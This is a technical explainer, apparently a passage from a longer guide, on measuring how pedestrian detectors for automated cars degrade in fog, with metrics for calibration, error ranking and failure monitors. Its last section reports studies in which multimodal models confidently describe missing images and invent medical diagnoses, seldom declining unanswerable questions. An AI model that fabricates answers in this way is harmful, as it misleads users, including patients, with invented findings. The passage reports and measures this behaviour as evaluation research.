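The slope depends on the scale of the horizontal axis, so it means little unless the tester states that scale. Against visibility in metres, B's recall falls fastest between 75 and 50 m, by 1.7 percentage points per metre, compared with 0.9 between 100 and 75 m. But against fog density, β, which is about 3.0 divided by the visibility, recall falls faster between 100 and 75 m, by 23 points per 0.01 of β, compared with 21 between 75 and 50 m.

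The largest drop in recall between neighbouring points is 0.17 for A and 0.42 for B, in both cases from 75 to 50 m. The straight line between those points is only a guess, because B's recall might fall steadily over the 25 m or collapse within two or three metres. The makers would have to test at 70, 65 and 60 m to find out.

A's recall is down to the required 0.90 at 200 m, so it falls short in fog that the ODD permits. If the straight line is right, B's recall falls to 0.90 at about 95 m and to 0.70 at about 74 m. B's measured recall meets the requirements at 100 m and 75 m, while A's clearly fails at 100 m. B's result at 75 m is less certain because its interval extends below 0.70. If its recall stayed at 0.72, the makers would need a sample of about 2,000 pedestrians to exclude 0.70 from the interval.

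The curve also has to extend beyond the limit that matters. *COD10K-C* (2026), a benchmark for finding camouflaged objects, adds fog by blending the whole picture with white at strengths of 12% to 44%. The strongest setting leaves 56% of the contrast. For a pedestrian 30 m away, that corresponds to a visibility of roughly 155 m, so a fog curve with the same settings would stop well short of the example car's limit of 100 m visibility.

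A performance curve can look flat because the test conditions were not severe enough. Becker and colleagues report that modern detectors may stay fairly stable over the usual five severity levels and then deteriorate sharply beyond the highest. Most of the programs used to alter the images cannot go past that level. Testers can approximate a stronger effect by applying the same one twice, but Becker and colleagues advise reporting those results separately because they fall outside the original scale.

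### Why the smoother curve is the worse one

A is the wrong choice for this car, even though its recall declines more smoothly than B's and it finds many more pedestrians in thick fog. At 100 m visibility the car drives at 50 km/h, and A misses 18% of pedestrians 30 m away, when the limit is 10%. A smooth decline is not enough for graceful degradation, because recall can gradually fall below the requirement.

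B's steep drop creates a different risk. If the car overestimates visibility by 10 m, it can stay in its reduced mode when visibility is really 65 m. By interpolation, B finds only about 55% of pedestrians at 30 m in those conditions, compared with 63% for A. At 50 m it finds 30%. A car with detector B therefore has to recognise the 75 m limit reliably, or withdraw earlier to allow for error in its visibility reading.

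### Four scores and what they hide

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the mean corruption error along with their ImageNet-C benchmark. Let E(c, s) be a model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and E₀(c, s) the error rate of a baseline model on the same images. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) / Σ E₀(c, s),

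where both sums run over the severity levels. The mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over all corruptions. A value below 1 means fewer errors than the baseline.

The relative version first subtracts the error on clean images. With the brackets written out, as in *DFM-X* (2023), it is

relative CE(c) = Σ (E(c, s) − E_clean) / Σ (E₀(c, s) − E₀,clean),

again averaged over the corruptions. It measures how much worse the model gets, whatever its starting point.

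For object detectors, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, used retained performance:

retained performance = (mean performance over all corruptions and severities) / (performance on clean images).

The mean leaves out the clean images. For A it is (0.90 + 0.82 + 0.70 + 0.53) / 4 ≈ 0.74, and dividing by 0.95 gives 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.76 for B.

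Worst-condition performance is the lowest value found under any tested corruption and severity, or min P(c, s), where P is the performance.

To calculate the corruption errors of A and B, we need a baseline. Suppose it is an older detector whose error rate, the share of pedestrians it misses, is 10% in clear weather and 20%, 30%, 45% and 65% at the four levels of fog.

| Score for fog | A | B | Better detector by this score |
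|---|---|---|---|
| Mean recall, clear weather included | 0.78 | 0.78 | Neither |
| Corruption error | 0.66 | 0.67 | A |
| Relative corruption error | 0.71 | 0.79 | A |
| Retained performance | 0.78 | 0.76 | A |
| Worst-condition recall | 0.53 | 0.30 | A |
| Smallest margin above the requirement | −0.08 | +0.02 | B |

Only the last row shows which detector the makers can use, because it compares recall with the requirement at each visibility down to 75 m.

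The corruption error adds up all severities, so B's very poor result at 50 m outweighs its advantage at 100 and 200 m. The mean over several corruptions also depends on the baseline. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) explains that dividing by the baseline's error allows for some corruptions being harder than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich state that any baseline will do, but the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one detector misses 20% of pedestrians in fog and 40% in glare, and another misses 30% in each. Against a baseline that misses 40% in fog and 80% in glare, the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.56, where lower is better. Against a baseline that misses 80% in fog and 40% in glare, the first scores 0.63 and the second 0.56.

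Relative scores can make a bad detector look perfect. A detector that finds half the pedestrians in every condition has a relative corruption error of 0 and a retained performance of 1. A better model can also get a worse relative score because it has more accuracy to lose. In the 2019 results, the classifier ResNet-50 had a lower clean error than the older AlexNet (23.9% compared with 43.5%) and a 23% lower mean corruption error, but its relative score was worse.

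Retained performance can also rise even when corruption lowers the score by the same number of points. Michaelis and colleagues tested the detector Faster R-CNN with networks of different sizes. Under corruption, average precision fell from 36.3 to 18.2 with the smallest network and from 41.3 to 23.4 with the largest. Both lost about 18 points, but retained performance rose from 50% with the smallest to 57% with the largest.

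### Average or worst case

An average describes performance in use only if each condition is weighted by how often the system meets it, as in the earlier estimate of the miss rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by their approximate real-world frequency. They contrast it with robustness to an attacker, which concerns the worst small change that someone could design for a particular classifier. But their benchmark weights all corruptions and severities equally, although some are far more common on the road than others.

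Suppose 95% of the pedestrians whom the example car meets are in clear weather, 3% at 200 m visibility, 1% at 100 m, and 0.5% each at 75 and 50 m. A then misses 5.6% of all pedestrians and B misses 3.5%. The two tied in the unweighted average, but B is now clearly ahead because clear weather carries most of the weight. For the same reason, B would still miss only 3.7% of all pedestrians if it detected none at 50 m.

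The main argument for reporting the worst condition is that good results in sunshine do not help a pedestrian in fog. But the lowest score depends heavily on which conditions the testers include. If they added a visibility of 10 m, any camera would fail, and the lowest score would no longer distinguish between detectors. Chance also pulls the lowest score down. If a detector has a true recall of 0.90 in each of 15 conditions and the testers use 100 pedestrians per condition, the lowest score will typically be about 0.85.

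For acceptance decisions, the smallest margin between performance and requirement is a better worst-case measure, because it covers only conditions in which the car offers a service and compares performance in each condition with the requirement for that condition. An equally weighted benchmark average cannot replace this margin or the exposure-weighted average. It can be useful for research on general robustness if the researchers also publish the results for each condition.

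McCoppin and colleagues describe ROBY, another tool that builds the requirement into a score. It divides the range of severities over which a model meets its threshold by the whole range considered plausible. With a threshold of 0.90 and fog densities from clear weather to 50 m visibility, A would score 0.25 and B about 0.54. Extending the range to thicker fog would lower both scores even if the detectors stayed the same, so scores are comparable only if they use the same maximum severity.

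### Weighting errors by their consequences

Recall treats all missed pedestrians alike. The simplest correction is to give each pedestrian i a weight wᵢ and calculate

weighted miss rate = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where mᵢ is 1 if the detector misses that pedestrian and 0 otherwise. Suppose 20 of 100 pedestrians are in the car's lane, close to its stopping distance, and 80 are on the far pavement. The makers give those in the lane a weight of 1 and the others 0.1. If one detector misses eight people in the lane and two on the pavement, its weighted miss rate is 29%. If another misses one in the lane and nine on the pavement, its rate is 7%. Both have a recall of 0.90.

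Choosing the weights takes judgement, and distance alone is a poor measure of danger. A pedestrian 10 m away behind a fence may matter less than one 40 m away who is stepping off the kerb. To avoid choosing weights by hand, developers can run the planning software twice on the same recording, once with the detector's boxes and once with the true ones. Comparing the two planned paths and speeds shows how the detector's errors would have affected the plan.

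Testers can express a loss of detection range as the speed at which the car would hit a pedestrian standing in the lane. From 50 km/h, the example car stops in time if it detects her at 30 m. If it detects her at 25 m, it hits her at about 13 km/h. At 20 m the impact speed is 28 km/h, and at 10 m it is 46 km/h. A drop in detection range from 60 to 40 m doesn't change the result, because the car stops in time either way, but the lost 20 m might matter on a wet road.

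With this approach, a cautious planner may slow down near every junction and hide detection errors that a faster one would expose. The makers should therefore keep the ordinary recall figures alongside the consequence measure, and recalculate the consequence measure whenever they change the planner.

### The farthest distance at which detection is reliable

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, proposed a measure in metres that takes account of how much a detector's output fluctuates. For an object at distance x, they multiply the IoU of the detector's box by its confidence to obtain a score y between 0 and 1. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is

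PCD = max { x : P(y > y_min) > p_min },

or the farthest distance at which the score exceeds a chosen minimum with more than a chosen probability.

To estimate that probability, they first fit a smooth curve to the scores, which gives the average score at each distance. They then look for distances at which the scatter around the curve changes significantly, and calculate one standard deviation for each stretch between those distances. They assume that the scores at a given distance follow a normal distribution.

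Suppose the minimum score is 0.5 and the required probability is 0.8. At 30 m the average score is 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the probability that the score exceeds 0.5 is about 88%. At 40 m the average is 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the probability is only 60%. The PCD therefore lies between the two distances, even though the average is above the minimum at both.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measure on 1,231 images from the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track where towers can produce artificial rain. The images show a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian at distances of 4 to 250 m. The paper's main text puts the rainfall at 64 mm per hour, while its supplement gives 20 and 40 mm, so the exact severity is unclear. The table shows the average PCD for the car, in metres, over a range of minimum scores and probabilities:

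| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, street lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

The best and worst detectors on a clear day swapped places on a rainy night, so a team that chose its detector by clear-day performance would have picked the worst one for rain at night. GLIP and Grounding DINO are general models that find whatever object a text prompt names, here "car". Both kept a useful range at night, but two models are too few to conclude that such models are generally more robust.

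PCD largely agreed with standard metrics in 11 of the 16 combinations of task, object and condition. It did not agree on the rainy night, when DyHead had the highest average precision for the car but GLIP had a PCD 16 m longer, because GLIP's scores were higher and fluctuated less.

For the dummy pedestrian on a clear day, the longest average PCD was 27 m, again with GLIP. GLIP could still pass the example car's test at 30 m, because the average includes very strict thresholds. Its figure rose to 35 m in daytime rain. Rain is unlikely to have helped, so the increase suggests how much results can vary with one dummy on one track. The dummy also wore a plastic poncho in every run, which produced a halo that made it easier to see.

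Confidence scores do not mean the same thing in different detectors, so a detector that gives lower scores can have a shorter PCD than another with identical boxes. The tests also kept only the most confident box with the right label in each image, so additional false boxes did not affect the result. For emergency braking, Jiang and colleagues suggest low thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3 to detect people early. A required probability of 0.3 would be too low for a car that must find 90% of pedestrians. Its makers could instead lower the minimum score and keep the required probability high.

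The paper, *Perception Characteristics Distance*, appeared at CVPR 2026, a leading computer-vision conference.

### Confidence at the stopping distance

A February 2026 study from NIST, the US standards institute, also relates detection to stopping distance. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues tested five detectors on a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. The car passed the test if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, and stayed above that value afterwards. Confidence values below 0.20 counted as zero.

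The first 972 simulated scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. Another 1,056 scenarios used more severe weather and more obstacles. Many runs passed. Fog and a low sun degraded performance most among the weather conditions, but an obstruction could cause a failure even in clear weather. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, average confidence was almost zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 only within 13.55 m.

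Confidence sometimes fell as the car came closer. In one simulation with the ambulance on a rainy night, it rose to 0.68 at 16.55 m, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. The same thing happened on a real road at 10 mph, with a person standing in front of the sign. Average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 m, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, and recovered at about 7 m, just before the stopping distance of 6 m. The PCD formula takes only the farthest successful detection, so it could give 28 m here and leave out the later drop. For braking, the makers should use the distance within which detection remains reliable all the way to the object.

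In a second road test, at 25 mph, all five detectors missed the partly hidden sign until the car was closer than its stopping distance of 19 m, so their close agreement did not mean they were right.

The pass criterion is too lenient in rain. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car at 30 mph with a reaction time of one second needs about 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt, but they used the dry distance in every simulation. A car that reached the required detection confidence at 30 m in heavy rain would have passed, although it could not have stopped in time. The criterion may be too strict in other cases. If four detectors report 90% confidence and the fifth detects nothing, the average is 0.72 and the test fails.

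The paper describes selected failures of these detectors but gives no overall failure rate. The simulator's images were not photorealistic, and the road tests served only as a qualitative check.

### What average curves and single sensors leave out

*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR all decline steadily as the severity of mixed corruptions increases. Average performance over many corruptions can decline steadily even if each corruption causes a sudden collapse, because the collapses can occur at different severities. The steady decline therefore does not contradict the abrupt failures that Becker and colleagues saw under simulated camera faults.

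The vehicles at NIST and on the Virginia track both carried lidar and radar, but the published scores come from cameras alone, so they don't measure how well another sensor would compensate. To measure this, the makers of a car with several sensors should plot one curve with every sensor working and another for each sensor they switch off.

Suppose a radar raises recall from 0.97 to 0.98 in clear weather and from 0.30 to 0.75 at 50 m visibility. If the radar fails on a sunny day, recall drops by only 0.01, but it will fall to 0.30 when the car next meets fog that thick. Engineers who test sensor loss only in clear weather would therefore wrongly conclude that the car can safely keep driving as before.

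### Training on the test corruptions

Developers can raise a benchmark score by adding the benchmark's own corruptions to the training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask researchers who do it to say so clearly. They cite experiments by Vasiljevic and colleagues (2016), in which training on one type of blur did not prepare models well enough for others, and training on several could slightly reduce performance. Geirhos and colleagues also found in 2017 that training on specific corruptions did not generalise.

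This evidence is old and comes from much smaller models, so it does not prove that current models have the same limit. The objection to the score still holds, because once a model has trained on the benchmark's corruptions, its score no longer measures how it handles unfamiliar ones.

A car's training data should still include fog, even if that makes fog less useful as a test, because the car will meet fog and its makers want it to perform well there. Better recall in fog is then evidence only about fog, and the makers need other conditions to show wider robustness. Michaelis and colleagues reserved their 15 corruptions for the final test and supplied four others for use during development. They also found that training on street and everyday images repainted in the style of various artists improved results across the corruptions, none of which were in the training set. The 2023 survey lists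 another test set whose corruptions look different from those in ImageNet-C.

For the example car, the most useful check is a test in real fog. Suppose the makers train B on artificial fog, and its recall at 75 m visibility rises from 0.72 to 0.90 on new images made with the same software. If its recall rises only to 0.74 in real fog, B has mainly learned to handle the software's fog.

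## Measuring whether the system recognises its own failures

A car that relies on detector B has to notice when fog becomes too thick, because the detector then misses most pedestrians. The degradation curve does not tell the makers whether the car will notice. They have to measure this separately, and the common measures answer three different questions:

- Does the system's confidence match its accuracy?
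- Do its wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones?
- Does it recognise inputs that are unlike its training data?

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated when its scores reflect the actual probability of being correct. Of all the boxes with a score of 0.8, for example, about 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the boxes into bins by score, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and calculate

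ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |cₖ − aₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of boxes in bin k, N is the total number of boxes, cₖ is the average score in the bin and aₖ is the share of its boxes that are right. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes with scores of 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 with scores of 0.6, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075.

Calibration often worsens in new conditions. *Synergizing between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2021) found that a detector trained on computer-generated streets was poorly calibrated on the real streets of Cityscapes, and that one trained on Cityscapes itself was significantly better calibrated. But calibration can also improve, as it did in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) when the new images were easier than the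 old ones. A low ECE in new conditions is therefore not evidence that the system has detected the change.

Developers can adjust the confidence scores after training. One method, isotonic regression, fits a rising curve that converts each score into the success rate of boxes with similar scores in a validation set. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study in which the method improved calibration on Foggy Cityscapes, a dataset with artificial fog, although fog still made the boxes less accurate. The curve leaves the order of the scores unchanged, apart from ties, so it cannot move errors with high scores below correct boxes with lower scores.

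### Whether errors have lower confidence

Suppose a classifier decides whether there is a pedestrian in the car's lane, and it gets 200 of 1,000 foggy images wrong. The system rejects the 200 answers with the lowest confidence. If 120 of these are wrong, 80 errors remain among the other 800 answers, or 10%. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the rejected answers would contain about 40 errors, and about 160 would remain, or 20%.

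The answered share in this example is 80%. Raising the confidence threshold lowers the answered share, and if the confidence scores are informative, it also lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, which the literature calls the risk:

| Answered share | Errors left | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 20% |
| 85% | 100 | 12% |
| 80% | 80 | 10% |
| 60% | 30 | 5% |
| 40% | 8 | 2% |

The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it in one number. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) calculates the error rate among the r most confident answers, then averages it over every r from 1 to the total number of answers. For the table, the area is about 0.055 if the risk approaches zero when the system answers only the smallest shares of inputs. It would be 0.20 if confidence were unrelated to whether answers were correct.

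A low AURC can simply mean that the model makes few errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, therefore subtract the area that a perfect ranking would give. If e is the error rate without rejection, that area is

e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e) = 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.021.

The lowest possible area under the risk-coverage curve is above zero because a system that answers more than 80% of these images must get some wrong. The system's area exceeds this minimum by about 0.034, a difference called the excess AURC. Both areas average the risk over different shares of images answered, including shares the car may never use, so the makers also need to measure the risk at the threshold they intend to release.

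Another common measure is the false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, often 95%. In the table, the system can catch 192 of the 200 errors, or 96%, by rejecting 600 answers. The other 408 rejections are false alarms, which is 51% of the 800 right answers. A car that had to catch nearly all the errors would therefore reject more than half of its right answers, even though an AURC of 0.055 might look good next to 0.20.

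### Why one good result does not imply another

A classifier that reports a confidence of 0.80 for every foggy image and is right 80% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its scores can't be used to decide which answers to reject. Another classifier with the same accuracy might report 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one. This ranks the answers perfectly, but the average confidence is about 0.99, so the ECE is about 0.19 if both scores fall in the same bin.

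*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions rather than whether it recognises unfamiliar images, because unfamiliar data are not always dangerous and familiar data are not always safe. A detector trained without snow may find every pedestrian in a snowfall, yet miss one in a dark coat on a street like thousands in its training set.

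*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The second network was also trained on images pasted together from parts of others, which made it slightly more accurate and better at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but worse at ranking its own errors on ordinary photographs. A team that measured only accuracy and unfamiliar-input detection would have chosen the second network.

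Image conditions can also change the relationship between a model's accuracy and how well it ranks its errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranked models for satellite and aerial images by accuracy and by excess AURC, a measure of error ranking. On clean images, the two orders had a rank correlation of about 0.73, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Under artificial cloud and sensor noise, the correlation fell as low as −0.53, meaning that the more accurate models tended to be worse at ranking their errors.

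### A clear-weather threshold in fog

Suppose the classifier that gets 200 of 1,000 foggy images wrong makes only 50 errors in 1,000 clear ones. Its makers choose a threshold that rejects 100 clear images, including 35 of the errors. That leaves 15 errors in 900 answers, or 1.7%. In fog, the same threshold rejects 150 images and leaves 100 errors in 850 answers, or 12%. The risk is seven times as high in fog, even though the system appears to be responding to the conditions by rejecting more images.

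Fog can also make the system too cautious. If it lowers the confidence of right answers as well as wrong ones, the old threshold may reject most images, and the car will withdraw in conditions it could have handled.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes two studies that set a detector's thresholds once, on images like its training data, and then used them in other conditions. Neither method guarantees a particular miss rate in those conditions. In one study, a detector trained on one set of street images and tested on another erred mostly by missing objects.

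The makers therefore need to measure the risk at the release threshold in every condition the ODD permits. They could set a stricter threshold for fog, but the car would then depend on its visibility estimate to determine when to apply it. Using the stricter threshold everywhere avoids that dependence but causes more false alarms in clear weather.

### A missed pedestrian has no score

All these measures need a confidence score for every error, but a missed pedestrian has no box, and so no score to calibrate or rank. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians in the fog and the detector draws 50 boxes, all with a score of 0.9. If 45 of the boxes are right, its ECE is zero, although it has missed 55 people.

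When a detector misses an object, it sometimes still produces a candidate box that scores below the detection threshold, perhaps 0.3, and a monitor can use that box as a warning. But there may be no such box. The 2022 review found that pretrained detectors assigned new kinds of objects to the background with high probability.

Testers can check for missed objects by recording whether the detector missed anyone in the whole image, or in the part that matters for braking. Suppose the detector misses someone in 200 of 1,000 foggy images. If a monitor flags 150 of these and 40 of the other 800, its detection rate is 75% and its false alarm rate is 5%. At the example car's 20 images a second, that is about one false alarm every second. The makers could require several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this delays the warning.

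### What a monitor can and cannot catch

A monitor is a separate function that checks the perception system while it is running. The main kinds differ in what they use as input, and therefore in which failures they share with the detector:

| Monitor | Input | Output | Failures it shares with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality check | The camera image | An alarm for blur, glare, drops or unusual noise | A small defect that hides a pedestrian but barely changes the image |
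| Comparison of sensors | Objects from the camera and from radar or lidar | Objects that only one sensor reports | People hidden from both, and weather that affects both |
| Comparison of models | Boxes from two models on the same image | Objects that only one model reports | Gaps in shared training data, and anything the camera does not capture |
| Consistency over time | Boxes from successive images | An alarm when a tracked object vanishes without a reason | A pedestrian whom the detector has never found |
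| Learned failure predictor | The image or the detector's internal values | The probability that the detector has made an error | Information missing from the image, and failures unlike those in its own training data |

Ferreira and colleagues find that conventional image-quality checks are good at detecting sensor defects and changes in light or weather, but poor at detecting new kinds of objects. A sharp picture of someone in a yellow coat would pass these checks. Another kind of input check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image, but the images that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly may not be the ones that the detector handles poorly.

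Comparing two models reveals their errors only when they make different mistakes. Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 pedestrians and each misses 100. If their errors were independent, both models would miss about 10 of the same people, and the comparison would reveal about 90 of the first model's misses. If the second model instead misses 60 of the 100 people the first missed, the comparison reveals only 40. Developers should therefore test a monitor on the detector's actual misses, because high accuracy over all images is little indication of how well it catches them.

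Consistency checks need a limit on how long an object may disappear. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections (0.45 s at 20 images a second), and five more lead to a crash. A single miss does no harm in this scenario, so the monitor has to catch runs of misses.

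Learned failure predictors are trained on examples of a detector's successes and errors. *LFA* (2026) uses several layers of a camera detector to predict whether its output for the current image contains errors. The most useful layers differed between datasets, so a monitor that works on one dataset may need retraining for another. *TRIM* (2026) uses summaries of a lidar detector's internal values over several moments to predict current or imminent misses. It distinguished failures better than an otherwise matched monitor that used only one moment.

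### A learned predictor in bad weather

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor for the detector YOLOv8. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the image from DINO, a general vision model trained without labels. Two small networks reduce these inputs to 64 numbers each, and the monitor measures the angle between the two resulting vectors. A wide angle indicates that the detector has probably missed someone. During training, an image counted as unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person in it.

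On ordinary photographs from COCO, the monitor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 92.9%. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the chest X-ray example, and 50% means chance. Three methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs scored only 52.5–54.3%, which is unsurprising because the photographs were similar to the training data and most of the errors had nothing to do with unfamiliarity.

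Zimmermann and colleagues then set the monitor's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 5% of safe images. Recall rose from 64.3% over all the images to 84.5% over those the monitor accepted. On images with rain, snow or fog, the same threshold increased recall only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor's benefit fell from about 20 percentage points to about 5, even though YOLOv8 itself did slightly better on the weather images than on the ordinary ones.

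Recall over accepted images also needs careful interpretation because it leaves out everyone in the rejected images. A crowded photograph is more likely to contain at least one missed person, so a monitor could raise recall partly by rejecting crowded images. The paper's conclusion gives recall as about 85% on both ordinary and unfamiliar images, but the average in its results is 34.2% over six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches and tattoos.

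Unlike the unfamiliar-input methods, the monitor was trained on labelled failures. A version with the same inputs and labels but a conventional output layer reached 83.7% on ordinary photographs, so using the angle added less than a percentage point. The comparison also left out a simple score built from YOLOv8's own confidence values, such as the number of low-confidence candidate boxes. The results therefore show that learning from failures helps, but not how much of the gain requires a second vision model.

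### Whether elaborate methods beat plain confidence

For classifiers, the plain confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, the highest class probability the network outputs. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites 2023 work in which this score was still the best at detecting errors across many datasets and networks. *VOLTA* (2026) describes a trade-off in which many methods that recognise unfamiliar inputs better than this score does are worse at separating right from wrong answers on familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the standard families of methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs do not address whether an input is unfamiliar. For instance, a classifier can be unsure about a van that resembles a lorry, however many vans it has seen.

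Shin and Kim compared plain confidence with 18 other scores that need no retraining. They used the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C, as well as drawings and naturally difficult images. The table shows the average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers, for three networks and some of the scores:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
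| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| ViM | 0.707 | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Deep kNN | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

None of the 16 scores that are not combined with plain confidence outperformed it on any of these networks. Deep kNN, which measures the distance to the nearest training images, did no better than chance on the first network.

Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, supplements plain confidence with a measure of how unusual the image is for the predicted class. Measured by excess AURC, it matched or beat plain confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test condition. Most of the gains were small, and the largest came where plain confidence performed worst. The method fails when a misclassified image looks typical of the wrong class, which is when a warning would be especially valuable.

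An extra score can help more when some inputs belong to no known class. Li and colleagues tested systems that accept an answer only if the image seems familiar and the confidence is high enough. On the OpenOOD benchmark, adding the familiarity score clearly improved results for images very unlike the training data, but helped little for similar ones. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing heavy and light artificial fog.

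Li and colleagues count it as an error whenever the system accepts an unfamiliar image. This makes sense for an object of an unknown class, because every available answer is wrong. It would be misleading for fog, because a correctly detected pedestrian would count as an error.

Any new score for classifiers should therefore have to beat plain confidence. A learned predictor is more useful for missed pedestrians, which the detector doesn't score, but the weather results show that the predictor needs its own degradation curve.

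### Multimodal models that answer without an image

A general-purpose multimodal model can decline in words to answer a question, so testers can give it images that do not support an answer and count how often it invents one. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, March 2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories. GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With added instructions of a kind common in benchmark testing, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

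Invented findings can be dangerous. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to diagnose each of five types of medical image, without supplying the images. Its answers favoured disease over normal findings, and common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the invented diagnosis would look the same as a real assessment.

Ordinary accuracy tests can hide the problem. On six benchmarks, four models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Evidently, models can answer many of the questions from the text and general knowledge.

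*JMed48k* (May 2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, reports similar results. With the images removed from the exam questions, GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of the time and GPT-5 mini 20.3%. The other models almost never declined.

In April, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested images that were present but inadequate, along with questions that had no valid answer. They masked, cropped, blurred or darkened some images and rewrote some questions. The table shows results for science and medical questions under an ordinary prompt and under one that stressed the consequences of a wrong answer:

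| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions: ordinary / stricter prompt | Right on answerable questions: ordinary / stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.9% / 37.2% | 68.3% / 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% / 41.7% | 60.7% / 59.7% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 4.0% / 18.2% | 50.0% / 47.3% |

Under the ordinary prompt, the models therefore answered at least 95% of the questions that had no reliable answer. Under the stricter prompt, they answered considerably fewer, but still more than half.

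In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the stricter prompt and reasoned step by step. It abstained on 78.5% of the questions rewritten to be impossible, but on only 43.3% of those with blurred, dark or obstructed images and 26.2% of those with masked or cropped ones. Each group contained just 60 to 80 questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models tend to abstain when the problem is explicit and to attempt an answer when some evidence remains. Testing a camera system with a completely black image would therefore be too easy, because partial obstruction is harder to recognise.

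Adding a second model call to check each answer raised abstention further. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, abstention on unanswerable questions reached up to 92.1%, but the share of answerable questions answered correctly fell to 39.0%. A system that always abstains would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, so testers need to report both.

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (March 2026) illustrates both kinds of error in models that combine images, sound and text. In one example, MiniCPM inferred a cat from a passage about the horse Black Beauty, although all three inputs were corrupt and none contained a cat. In another, GPT-4o-Mini declined to identify a typewriter even though none of the inputs were corrupt.

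The commercial models in these tests have since had successors, so the rates apply only to the versions named. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October, offer an explanation that does not depend on a particular version. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Compared with the best possible model, the best model that ignores the image has an additional training loss of

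I(A; V | Q),

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question already makes the answer predictable, this penalty is small. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in training discourages an invented answer.

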